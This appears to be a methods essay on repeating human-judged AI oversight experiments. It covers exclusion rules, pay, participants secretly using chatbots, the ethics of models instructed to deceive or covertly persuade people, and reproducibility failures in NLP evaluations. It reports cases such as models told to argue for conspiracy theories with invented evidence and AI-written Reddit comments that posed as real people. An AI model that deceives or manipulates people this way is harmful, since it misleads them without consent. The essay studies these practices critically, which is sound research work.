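Suppose that 80 of the 960 decisions in the lighthouse study took less than two minutes, 20 of them after debates and 60 after consultancies. Judges were right in half of each group. Two judges made most of these fast decisions and averaged less than two minutes across all their decisions. Together they were right in 22 of their 40 debates and 20 of their 40 consultancies.

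| Rule | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 384 of 480 (80.0%) | 336 of 480 (70.0%) | 10.0 points |
| Drop decisions under two minutes | 374 of 460 (81.3%) | 306 of 420 (72.9%) | 8.4 points |
| Drop judges who average under two minutes | 362 of 440 (82.3%) | 316 of 440 (71.8%) | 10.5 points |

Both exclusion rules use the same limit, and a paper could describe either as "we excluded fast responders". But dropping individual decisions shrinks debate's lead over consultancy, while the other rule widens it. Dropping decisions helps consultancy more because three-quarters of the hasty decisions came from consultancies.

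Recchia and colleagues excluded all data from participants who averaged under two minutes per question or got more than three comprehension questions wrong. These rules may not have affected the two groups equally. Participants who were going to read both arguments had an extra comprehension question they could get wrong. They also had more to read, so they were probably less likely to average under two minutes. Reporting exclusions separately for each group would show whether the rules affected them differently. The number of replacements matters too, because 192 careful people out of 200 are a more ordinary sample than 192 out of 400.

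Some studies exclude part of a participant's work rather than the whole participant. In the first wave, Jain and colleagues used only each person's first 28 ratings, so that fast workers would not dominate. Judging from the reported averages, they collected about 20,000 ratings and analysed about 10,500. The aim was reasonable, but if people improve during a session, discarding their later ratings makes them look less accurate.

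### Choosing judges by their explanations

Khan and colleagues removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, and everyone whose written explanations they had rated "low" for quality. They had a good reason not to select judges by accuracy, since a method that needs an answer key would be useless in real oversight, where nobody has one.

A second team can recalculate agreement but can't easily reproduce the ratings of explanations. Two readers may disagree about what counts as poor reasoning or poor writing, and the same reader may become stricter after seeing several good examples. The problem is worse when researchers read explanations from the main experiment, because a reader who knows the correct answer will tend to find an argument for the wrong one careless. Excluding the person who wrote that argument then raises accuracy.

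Khan and colleagues avoided that by choosing their judges before the main trials. The subjective rule also probably had little effect. The agreement rule accounts for seven or eight of the 30 people, and the team removed nine, so only one or two can have been removed for their explanations alone. But even the agreement rule is relative, because it removes the bottom quarter of any group, however good. A judge can also score badly on it by being right when most others are wrong.

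A team that wants to use explanations should write down the criteria for each rating, with examples. Two people who don't know the answers or the procedure should then rate every explanation independently. Releasing the explanations and both sets of ratings would let others apply a different standard.

### Paying people in another country

Session fees need to be converted to hourly rates before they can be compared across studies. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the typical times for the tutorial, the questions and the final tests add up to 65 minutes, so the £18.16 fee came to nearly £17 an hour. Counting only the time spent on the questions would more than double the apparent rate.

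A second team that recruits online from the same country can pay the original rate, adjusted for any rise in wages. Setting pay is harder for a laboratory that recruits locally. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes ReproHum, a project in which partner laboratories rerun human evaluations from published language research. One pair of laboratories, in Heidelberg and Chicago, reran the same experiment, as did a pair in Dublin and Bielefeld. The laboratories follow a common approach, and when a detail of the original is unclear, they draft a solution that the project team moderates and both laboratories use. Fair pay needs an agreed rule of this kind, because two laboratories that each chose a "reasonable" wage could attract quite different people.

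Converting pay at the exchange rate, the obvious method, changes how attractive the work is. Suppose the lighthouse team paid $18 an hour where the minimum wage was $12, and that $18 is worth €16. An hourly wage of €16 is barely above the minimum in a country where the minimum is €14, but it is more than three times the minimum in a country where the minimum is €5, and may attract graduates there who would not normally do such work.

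It is usually better to keep pay at the same multiple of the local minimum wage. The original judges earned 1.5 times the minimum, so the new ones would earn €21 in the first country and €7.50 in the second. If the original study underpaid its judges, for example at half the minimum wage, or if the local minimum is too low to live on, the second team should pay a living wage and report the difference. Bonuses should stay in the same proportion to basic pay, and the paper should give both the original and converted amounts.

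The effect of pay on accuracy is unclear. Neither the £6 bonus nor the one Jain and colleagues offered significantly raised overall accuracy. But the £6 bonus was a remote prospect, while the second wave of the other experiment by Recchia and colleagues offered a far more direct bonus of $15 per correct answer. Someone who got three-quarters of the 45 questions right would earn about $506 on top of $860, whereas people in the first wave could earn at most $940.

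### Participants who use AI themselves

Participants can now copy a chatbot's answers or have an automated agent complete the session. This can bias a comparison as well as add noise. Khan and colleagues tested both people and models as judges. People were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, while models were right in 76% and 54%. If a fifth of the people had secretly copied a model's verdicts, people's reported accuracy would have been about 86% and 73%, and the advantage of debate over consultancy would have grown from 10 points to 12.

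In other designs, hidden AI use would look like good oversight. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, a participant who secretly consulted a better model than the one provided would have seemed skilled at catching mistakes.

The team told participants not to use Google or any other outside service. To tell people from AI systems, it ended the session with a logic puzzle it had built to be too hard for GPT-4. The puzzle was a weak check even then, because people could give up after ten minutes and guess, so a wrong answer did not identify a machine. Someone could also use a chatbot for the main task and solve the puzzle unaided. Models are now much stronger than GPT-4, so a correct answer no longer suggests that the participant is a person.

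The screen recordings in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues offered a better check on its chatbot ban, though they would miss a chatbot used on a phone. Watching all of them would take about 1,700 hours, at 20 minutes for each of 5,088 answers. A team could instead watch a random sample and report how many sessions it checked and how many broke the rule.

The usual exclusion rules offer little protection against AI-generated answers, because they are designed to catch careless people. A chatbot can pass a comprehension quiz, an agent can wait two minutes before answering, and both can write explanations that earn high ratings.

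Automatic detectors can flag honest participants and miss people who used a chatbot. Suppose 20 of 200 participants use a chatbot, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. It flags 16 chatbot users and 9 honest participants, so more than a third of its flags are wrong. Excluding everyone it flags would still leave four chatbot users in the data. If the detector mistakes fluent writing for AI output, it would also remove some of the most articulate judges.

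A paper should print the exact instructions about AI use and describe every check. It should report how many people each check flagged under each procedure, what happened to their data and pay, and the main result with and without those people. Asking participants afterwards whether they used AI is also worthwhile if the team promises that the answer won't affect their pay, though some who used it will still deny it.

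Banning participants from using AI tools is not always the right choice, because people who oversee AI at work will often have other AI tools. A study of how well they do that job could instead give every participant the same assistant and log its use. A second team could repeat that condition more easily than a ban that some participants had quietly ignored.

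## Ethics review, consent and debriefing when models deceive participants

In many oversight experiments, researchers instruct a model to argue for a wrong answer, and they have to decide how much to tell participants about this before the session. The decision is partly a matter of fairness to participants, but it also affects the results, because people who expect falsehoods may distrust everything they read.

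### What participants know in advance

Dana, the judge in the lighthouse study, knew that one of the two debaters had to defend a wrong answer. She didn't know which one, but the team had not misled her about the experiment. The same is true of a consultancy if the judge knows that the adviser is often wrong.

Participants in Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories knew that they were talking to an AI and that information in the study might be inaccurate. They did not know that the researchers had instructed the model to argue for the theory or, in three of the four experiments, had allowed it to invent evidence.

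In other studies, participants don't know that a model is trying to persuade them. Some know they are in a study but can't tell which part of it is persuasion, while others don't know they are in one.

Research rules usually separate deception from incomplete disclosure. Radford University's *Deception in Research* defines deception as giving people false information and intentionally misleading them about a key aspect of the research, and incomplete disclosure as withholding information about the research's purpose or nature. By these definitions, Dana's team did neither. Costello's team withheld the model's instructions, which is at least incomplete disclosure. It is also deception if the model's role is a key aspect of the research, which seems the better reading when that role includes lying. Persuading people without their knowledge is incomplete disclosure if the team only stays silent,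 but deception if the model pretends to be a person.

The experiment in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) involved deception by any definition. The researchers gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and told them that AI was improving its movements. They staged a setup error and attached a sensor that measured nothing. The consent form also helped make the story credible. The researchers explained the deception at the end.

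### What the rules require

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, applies to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). An institutional review board (IRB), the US name for an ethics committee, reviews most such research, but some low-risk studies are exempt.

The exemption most relevant to oversight experiments covers "benign behavioral interventions". Participants must be adults who agree in advance, and the intervention must be brief, harmless and painless, with no reason to expect that they will find it offensive or embarrassing. The exemption also sets conditions on privacy. If a study deceives participants about its nature or purposes, it qualifies only if they agree to take part after being told that they will be "unaware of or misled regarding" these matters (quoted in Oregon State University's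 *Benign Behavioral Interventions*).

An advisory committee to the US Department of Health and Human Services explained these terms in *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (HHS, 2017). It took "brief" to mean between a few minutes and a few hours, all on one day. In one of its examples, restaurant customers agree to a survey, knowing that the researchers will reveal some aspects of the study only at the end. The researchers then vary whether the bill suggests a tip, and this study qualifies. A study using a simulated dating app that rejects every student does not qualify, even if the students have agreed to some deception, because many would feel humiliated. Playing music to nursing-home residents every night for two weeks is harmless but doesn't qualify because it isn't brief.

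A study that does not qualify for the exemption can still go ahead if a review board approves it. The board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare.

The American Psychological Association's standard, which binds psychologists, allows deception only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. It forbids deceiving people about research likely to cause pain or severe distress. Researchers must explain the deception as early as they can, at the latest when data collection ends, and let participants withdraw their data. This debriefing requirement is stricter than the US exemption, for which HHS says only that researchers should consider debriefing.

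Universities may add their own rules. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) bars deception about anything that would affect a person's willingness to participate. Oversight researchers can check whether their deception would have this effect by describing the full design to a few dozen people from the same recruitment site and asking whether they would still take part.

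European rules vary by country. Switzerland's law on human research mainly covers diseases and the workings of the body, so a study of online persuasion normally goes to a university committee, whose opinion may be only advisory. Researchers are still expected to obtain consent. In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst said that people who take part in research are providing a service and are therefore entitled to know about even low risks. The European Union's AI Act prohibits purposefully manipulative AI techniques that distort people's behaviour and impair informed decisions, but it exempts systems built solely for scientific research.

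### Arguing people into conspiracy beliefs

The experiments by Costello and colleagues are a useful model because the team set out to create false beliefs and then measured whether it had removed them.

1. The ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) declared all four experiments exempt, under protocol number E-6485.
2. US adults gave consent online after reading that information in the study might not be accurate.
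3. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The team kept only people who answered between 25 and 75.
4. The software randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. People could send up to ten messages, or stop after two. The typical chat lasted five to ten minutes.
5. Participants rated their belief again.
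6. Everyone assigned to hear the case for the theory then read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. They had to confirm that they understood they had probably seen false claims.
7. They had a second chat with a fresh copy of GPT-4o. It had the first transcript and the first model's instructions, and its task was to rebut each false claim.
8. They rated their belief a third time.

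In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points in the first chat and fell by 19.2 after the correction, ending about six points below its starting level. In the second, it rose by 11.9 points and fell by 15.4, ending about three points below its starting level. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories false, so most people who ended below their starting level had become more accurate.

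This is strong evidence that an immediate, specific correction works on average, but participants gave the third rating straight afterwards. The false claims might regain some influence after a few weeks, once people have forgotten the rebuttals. People who have just confirmed that an AI misled them may also feel they ought to report less belief. The experiments can't show whether the written notice alone would have been enough, because everyone who heard the false case got both the notice and the second chat.

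The third rating also covered only the theory the person had discussed. In the first experiment, hearing the case for one theory increased belief in others and raised trust in AI by half a point on a seven-point scale. The team did not measure belief in other theories or trust in AI again after the correction. A follow-up should measure both, contact people a month later, and report how many still believe the theory more than they did at the start.

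The team reported that everyone who heard the false case completed the debriefing before leaving. In most online studies, though, some people close the browser partway through. Researchers can send them the correction through the recruitment site, and should pay them for reading it.

The researchers also limited the harm in their fourth experiment, which tested whether people would spread the theories. They asked participants to write a mock social media post and say how likely they would be to share it, instead of having them publish anything.

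Most oversight experiments need a simpler debriefing, because they have an answer key. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) told its quiz-takers afterwards whether a person or an AI had tried to persuade them, and gave them the correct answers, except for questions about future events, whose answers nobody knew yet. In the lighthouse study, a list of the 40 correct answers would do. If the questions were medical, each answer should come with a short explanation and a source, because a participant might act on a mistake.

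### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-written comments to test persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The users had not consented to the study and did not know it was taking place.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released. The experimenters' software had tailored some of them to the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which other models had guessed from the person's earlier posts. 43% of the comments included claims to a personal identity or experience. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black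 man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The experimenters had read every comment before posting it to check that it was harmless. They argued that revealing the use of AI would have made the study impossible, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments.

A university ethics committee had reviewed the project, called it exceptionally challenging, and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that this advice was not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers went ahead without informing anyone. They contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and users found out from the moderators'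 public post on 26 April. The post was a poor substitute for debriefing because people who had stopped visiting the forum could easily have missed it.

The study would not have qualified for the US exemption, since nobody had agreed to take part. It also seems to fail the psychologists' test, because the team had not tried the alternatives. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. That method would not have shown how people respond in a live argument, but the Zurich team could have approached the moderators, who said they were happy to help researchers if contacted beforehand. Even if they had refused, that would not have shown that every alternative was unworkable.

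The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying that the risks were minimal and the insights important. The researchers later decided not to publish. According to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database, the committee planned to adopt a stricter review process and consult online communities before future experiments.

The lack of consent also made the findings harder to check. No other team could responsibly repeat the experiment. The released comments don't show which model wrote each one or whether it was personalised, as Jaidka and Ahmed note, so outsiders can't use them to test whether personalisation made the comments more persuasive.

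### Hidden persuasion with consent

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied hidden persuasion among people who had agreed to join a study. They built a chatbot with web search and voice features, recruited registered voters from three US states, and let them use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of these groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

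Yale and Columbia both deemed the study exempt, and the paper lists both protocol numbers. Participants gave consent before the first survey, after reading about the study's length, the pay and the possibility that they would see persuasive information. An alert system notified the researchers of unsafe conversations so that they could respond. The paper's ethics section does not mention a debriefing.

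Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted views on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. A change that small is unlikely to have caused serious harm, and because the topic is a matter of opinion, there was no wrong answer to correct. Participants might still have wanted to know that their chatbot was meant to change their views.

The case for debriefing is stronger for an earlier pilot in the same study. For nine days in July 2026, the researchers instructed the chatbot to tell about half of the 4,423 people enrolled that social media benefits mental health, and not to volunteer any harms. The others got a balanced account. The chatbot had to drop the argument if a user seemed distressed. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.10 three weeks later. After eight weeks, people who had used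 it were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. Debriefing participants immediately would have exposed the main experiment, which began a week after the pilot ended. In long studies, early participants may therefore hold a mistaken belief for months before the team can correct it.

The paper doesn't say which exemption the two universities applied. Eight weeks is far longer than "brief" as HHS describes it, and the nursing-home example fails for that reason alone. The boards may have read the rule more loosely, as they are free to do, or used another exemption. Costello and colleagues don't name theirs either. Their chats were brief, but it is unclear whether agreeing to see inaccurate information also means agreeing to be misled about the study. A second team at another university couldn't assume its board would decide the same way.

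### Whether warnings make people too suspicious

The more a team tells participants about the deception in a study, the less they may resemble real overseers. People using an AI system at work usually expect it to help, but a participant who has just read about fabricated evidence may check every sentence.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of warnings. 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them at ten scripted points. For example, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative. Two groups read a briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand, and two others got warnings during the chat. All participants could flag messages that seemed manipulative.

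| Group (30 people each) | Followed the chatbot's steering | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, then writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings during the chat | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

After a correction for multiple tests, only the warnings that people could dismiss made a significant difference (p = 0.004; p = 0.073 for each briefing). But the groups were small, and the two briefings gave almost the same result. Combining them gives a reduction of about 12 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 4 to 20. This comparison was unplanned, so it is only suggestive. Still, it would be unwise to read the original p-values as evidence that briefings have no effect.

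Vaguer warnings may affect results less. In *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, Hedrih (2026) reported on an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive, though most people believed the labels. Participants in the study by Costello and colleagues had read that information might be inaccurate, and the model still persuaded them. Neither result is conclusive, because a label naming the author is not a warning about lies, and Costello's team had no unwarned group, so its effects might have been larger without the warning. Velez and colleagues accept that the effect they measured may have been reduced because participants knew the model might try to persuade them.

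The conflict between informed consent and realism is smaller for debate than for other procedures. A real judge in a debate would also know that the two sides disagree and that at least one must be wrong, so telling participants this makes the experiment more realistic. In a consultancy, where the judge hears from a single adviser, a warning about deception is more likely to change the result. It could raise accuracy in consultancies but not in debates, which would shrink debate's lead.

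Suspicion can also change how people judge without changing their overall score. Suppose judges who get no warning accept 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, and a warning lowers both rates by 15 percentage points.

| Judges | Accept right advice | Accept wrong advice | Accuracy if the adviser is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if the adviser is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
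| Ordinary | 90% | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Warned | 75% | 45% | 65% | 73% |

An experiment in which the adviser is wrong half the time would find no effect of the warning, even though the same warning would lower judges' scores by 12 points when the adviser is usually right. A team should therefore report separately how often judges accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice, and should tell judges roughly how often the adviser is right. Recchia's team did something close to this in its first experiment, where participants knew that the model was right most of the time.

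When a team can't reveal the model's role without spoiling the study, it can ask participants to agree to some concealment. Guidance from Brown University suggests telling them that the researchers will not explain some parts until the study has ended. This respects participants' choice without revealing what the deception is. A gap between consent and the session may also help, such as the four weeks of ordinary use that Velez and colleagues included before their main experiment, though participants should get a short reminder that they are still in a study.

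Randomising a warning's wording is the best way to find out how much the warning matters. In the lighthouse study, half of the judges could read "some arguments may be wrong" and the other half "some advisers have instructions to defend a wrong answer". If debate's lead is similar in both groups, the wording probably matters little. The comparison needs a large sample, but a second team could use even a rough estimate to decide how careful to be about the wording.

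Teams can also ask participants what they suspected. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) checked whether any of its 165 participants had taken part in deception experiments before, and none reported having done so. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) hid whether each partner was a person or an AI. It did not ask participants which they thought it was, because most had further conversations to come and the question could have affected them. Teams can avoid that problem by asking a single open question after the last session but before the debriefing.

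### Review for companies and independent groups

A study that a company pays for itself may fall outside the Common Rule, because no federal department is involved. The company may still need an ethics review to publish in a journal or work with a university, and its participants deserve the same protection either way.

Research groups outside universities usually get ethics review by working with a university. MIT's committee reviewed the conspiracy experiments, which included researchers from FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has an internal Research Assurance Board. That board, an Oxford committee and MIT all approved the research for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Other organisations, such as the institute behind *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, run their own committees. A group with neither option can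 pay an independent review board.

An internal committee knows the technology, but it may be reluctant to stop a study that its employer wants. For research that involves deception, an outside review is worth the delay. The Zurich case shows that reviewers also need the power to stop a study. A group setting up its own process should therefore adopt a written rule, before the first application, that no study may start without approval.

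### What a paper should publish

A second team needs the actual wording of the approved materials, not just the statement that "the study received ethical approval", so that it can write its own application and give its participants the same expectations.

| Item | What to print | Why a second team needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The committee, approval number, type of review and any exemption category | Another board can see what the first one decided |
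| Consent | The full text, including any agreement to concealment or data release | A single sentence may change how suspicious people are |
| Concealment | Everything the team withheld, and the model's exact instructions | Shows what the participants agreed to without knowing |
| Debriefing | The script, any correction prompt and the timing | Lets the team copy a correction that worked |
| Completion | How many people finished the debriefing, what they believed afterwards and how many withdrew their data | Shows whether anyone left with a false belief |
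| Suspicion | The question, when the team asked it and the answers | Helps explain a different result |
| Problems | Complaints, distress and safety alerts, with what the team did | Helps the next board estimate the risk |

Each study in this section publishes some of these items. Velez and colleagues print the hidden instruction in full, and Costello and colleagues include their debriefing prompts in the supplement. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) mentions university approval and says that participants were told afterwards if they had not been talking to other people, but its ethics statement gives neither an approval number nor the wording of that debriefing.

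Letting participants withdraw their data after the debriefing can bias the results. Those who feel most foolish about having believed a falsehood may be the most likely to withdraw, which would make participants seem harder to fool than they were. The team can't keep the withdrawn answers, but the paper should report how many people withdrew under each procedure.

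## Why most human evaluations in language research could not be repeated

The best evidence of the problems that missing records cause comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. NLP researchers often test a system with a human evaluation, in which people score its output, for example by rating summaries for fluency. Researchers generally regard these scores as the most trustworthy measure of quality and use them to check automatic measures, so an unreliable human evaluation can mislead other studies too.

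ReproHum is a project in which partner laboratories rerun published human evaluations to learn what makes some more repeatable than others. Rerunning a single study can't show this, and earlier reruns of the same study had sometimes given very different results. The team therefore planned a controlled experiment in three rounds, with two laboratories rerunning each evaluation in every round. In the first round, only the evaluators would be new. If the results were close enough, the second round would also change either the number of evaluators or the difficulty of the task, and the third would change both. If not, the laboratories would try again with more evaluators and an easier task.

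The team abandoned this plan while still setting up the reruns. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) explained in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* that nobody could repeat most of the published evaluations under the same conditions.

### From 177 papers to six experiments

In July 2022 the team searched papers published from 2018 to 2022 at ACL, a leading NLP conference, and in TACL, a journal, for the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants".

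| Stage | What remained | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 177 papers | |
| Suitable for a rerun | 116 papers | Most of the other 61 had no new human evaluation; 15 were too expensive, ran over a long period or needed specialists such as doctors |
| Author replied | 45 papers (39%) | 71 authors did not answer |
| Enough information to continue | 20 papers, with 28 experiments | 16 authors could not send the materials, 8 exchanges stalled, and 1 paper was too different from the others |
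| Every listed detail known | 20 experiments, from 15 papers | 8 experiments still had gaps |
| Chosen for rerunning | 6 experiments | The team wanted a balanced set |
| No flaw found | 1 experiment | 5 had at least one flaw |

The team went from 20 experiments to 6 because it needed equal numbers of experiments with few and many evaluators, spread evenly across levels of difficulty and of training or expertise, and too few of the 20 fitted. The reduction does not mean that the excluded experiments were of lower quality.

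The share of studies that seem repeatable depends on the criterion used. The researchers could have repeated the evaluations in fewer than 5% of the 116 papers from public information alone. With the authors' help, 20 papers (17%) had enough information to continue. The paper's headline figure is 13%, which matches the 15 papers with fully described experiments. That figure is the most useful one for another team, but it is still generous, because even after long exchanges with authors, the researchers kept finding questions they couldn't answer, such as whether the items had appeared in random order.

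### What the papers left out

The number of participants was unclear in 59 of the 116 papers, the type of participant in 37, and the number of judgments in 15. To check the 5% estimate, a companion paper, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), drew 20 papers at random from a larger pool of 631 that included a third venue, EMNLP. Only one of the 20 had released both the outputs shown to evaluators and the form they filled in. This is also 5%, but with a sample of 20 the true share could be as high as 25%.

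The companion paper also counted how many experiments had a clear value for each detail. The two columns below cover different experiments, and the second includes only those whose authors helped.

| Detail | Clear from public information (26 experiments) | Clear after authors helped (28 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 26 | 28 |
| Type of participant | 14 | 26 |
| Number of participants | 14 | 23 |
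| Items per participant | 13 | 24 |
| Instructions | 3 | 23 |
| Practice task | 2 | 24 |
| Training session | 1 | 24 |

Papers described the data well but gave poor descriptions of the evaluators. Part of the gap in the last two rows is probably due to papers not mentioning steps that never took place. Among the 24 experiments where the team could find out, none had trained its evaluators and only one had given them a practice session. An author who provided no training may not think to mention it, but a second team then can't tell whether there was no training or it wasn't reported. A sentence in the paper stating that there was none would be enough to resolve this.

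Some details the papers did report were misleading. When the team asked about "expert annotators", some authors said the annotators were graduate students or colleagues. In an oversight experiment, a description this vague could hide whether the judges already knew the answers.

### Why authors could not fill the gaps

The most common reason authors gave was that they had moved on, usually from a graduate student position, and had not kept the files. Some authors at companies said they could not share the information for business reasons. The 71 who never answered may have had complete records, so the figures measure what a determined outsider could obtain, which can be less than what exists.

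The outside team wrote to authors up to three times, at least a week apart, looked for newer addresses when old ones failed, and had a professor send the last message. Even when authors cooperated, the team had to ask further questions about 26 of the 28 experiments. It considered starting again with three or four times as many papers but decided that the correspondence would be unmanageable.

Most of this work would have been unnecessary if the authors had deposited the outputs, the form and the instructions in an archive when they submitted the paper. A laboratory can also require its students to deposit these materials before they graduate.

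### Flaws that appeared only during the rerun

Preparing to rerun an experiment meant studying its files closely, which exposed errors that reviewers had missed. Belz and colleagues list six kinds of error, all of which could occur in an oversight experiment.

| Flaw found | Possible effect in an oversight experiment |
|---|---|
| The paper gave wrong figures, so systems looked better or worse than they were | Debate's lead could come from a copying error |
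| The number of items in the paper did not match the files | Nobody could tell which decisions a percentage covers |
| A mistake in the randomisation left items unshuffled | If the correct answer usually appeared on the left, judges who favour the left would look accurate |
| The paper said that evaluators did equal amounts of work, but the files showed very unequal amounts | A few busy judges could dominate the result |
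| Some participants faced improvised attention checks; those who failed had to stop, but their earlier work stayed in | The mix of judges would depend on a rule that nobody had written down |
| Researchers used a preferred participant's judgments instead of an average | Researchers could pick the judge who agreed with them |

Five flawed experiments out of six is a high rate, but the sample is tiny, and not every flaw would overturn a conclusion. Reiter (2024), one of the project's leaders, wrote in *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments* that every paper the project had tried to replicate by January 2024 had flaws. Reiter also lists software errors that showed evaluators the wrong texts, badly designed forms that led to data-entry mistakes, and public code that differed from the code the researchers had run. When the code differs in this way, even a complete archive can mislead a second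 team.

Reiter argues that peer review can't catch most of these problems, because reviewers usually see neither the code nor the form and have no time to study the data. In a 2020 analysis of papers submitted to a medical journal, Carlisle judged 1% worthless from the text alone and 26% worthless when the detailed data were available. Reiter suspects that NLP would do no better, though nobody has run the same test there.

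The ReproHum team did not name the flawed papers, to protect their authors' reputations, so readers can't tell which published results to distrust. The decision still seems right, because the team found flaws only where authors had shared their files, and naming the papers would have punished the researchers who had helped most.

### Standardising each experiment and running it twice

Each way of handling the flaws had a drawback. Repeating an experiment with its errors would test whether the errors gave the same result twice, and correcting them would make the rerun a different experiment. Where descriptions were incomplete, the team would have had to guess different details for each experiment, so the experiments would no longer be comparable. The team could also have designed new evaluations, but these might not have resembled what NLP researchers do in practice.

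The team settled on a mixed approach. It would take a somewhat larger set of published experiments, compare fewer factors, standardise each experiment and correct it where necessary, and then have it run twice. It would measure repeatability by comparing the two new runs with each other, not with the original.

Correcting an error before repeating an experiment changes what the results can show. Suppose the lighthouse team's software had failed to shuffle the debaters, so that the correct answer was usually on the left. Two laboratories fix the error, and both find debate ahead by 3 points instead of 10. Their agreement would be good evidence that the corrected experiment is repeatable. It would also cast doubt on the 10-point lead, but it couldn't show whether that lead came from the shuffling error, chance or unusual judges. If both laboratories instead found a 10-point lead, that would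 support the claim that debate helps, but it wouldn't show that the first team had measured the effect properly.

Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, still compared the new results with the published ones as well as with each other. In the experiments reported in 2023, the laboratories had tried to match every detail of the original. The organisers dropped this approach as "ultimately infeasible", and from 2024 the two laboratories rerunning an experiment filled any gap in those details with the same agreed solution.

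Belz and Thomson defend the change by arguing that a sound evaluation should survive minor differences. That is a fair standard for a finding that others are supposed to rely on, because readers could not use a result that holds only with one unreported screen layout. But the change also makes a mismatch harder to interpret, since the original authors can always blame the detail that changed.

The experiments that reached the laboratories were also unusual in that the original researchers had agreed to take part and had supplied very detailed information. If researchers who keep careful records also run better experiments, the reruns will make the field look more repeatable than it is.

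### How far the numbers reach

The sample came from two venues over about five years. The search required two exact phrases, so it would have missed any paper that called its evaluators "annotators" or "raters" throughout. Authors who write "participants" may think more like behavioural scientists and describe their methods better. If so, reporting in the field as a whole would be worse than in this sample, but nobody has checked. Later figures for individual details are based on only 26 or 28 experiments.

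The sample is also getting old, and reporting may have improved since. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer generated texts. Most of the papers gave the sample size and said something about the evaluators, but only about half included the guidelines the evaluators followed. Even this count is generous, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however incomplete.

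Researchers' own accounts show more change in attitudes than in practice. For *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (2025), Thomson, Reiter and colleagues asked 149 researchers in 2022 and another 149 in 2024 the same questions. No single question about views or practice showed a significant change. When the team grouped the answers under three broader questions, attempts to repeat research and awareness of the problem had increased significantly, but the increase in steps that make one's own work easier to repeat was not significant. The paper doesn't report whether these tests allowed for each person having answered several of the grouped questions, so the significant increases may be less certain than they look.

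In 2024, 97% of respondents thought that work in their field should be easy to repeat, and only 9% were happy with how the field was handling this. Yet 57% agreed that others could easily repeat their own work without contacting them, and 66% said that they always or frequently published full details of their human evaluations. (The paper's text assigns the 66% to a different question, but its charts show that it belongs to this one.) ReproHum's estimate of 5% makes these answers hard to believe, even allowing for any improvement since 2022 and for the 57% covering all kinds of research. People who care about the subject were probably also more likely to answer the survey. The most likely explanation is that researchers overestimate how much they have written down, because they can fill the gaps from memory.

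Of the 36 researchers in the 2024 survey who had tried to repeat a human evaluation, 26 had trouble getting full details of the design, and 22 found some of the original conditions impossible to recreate. Among respondents, 64% said they would do more of this work if conferences reserved space for it, and 60% said they would if funders reserved money for it. In 2025, Belz and colleagues wrote that, despite conference checklists, authors still did not release enough for others to repeat their work.

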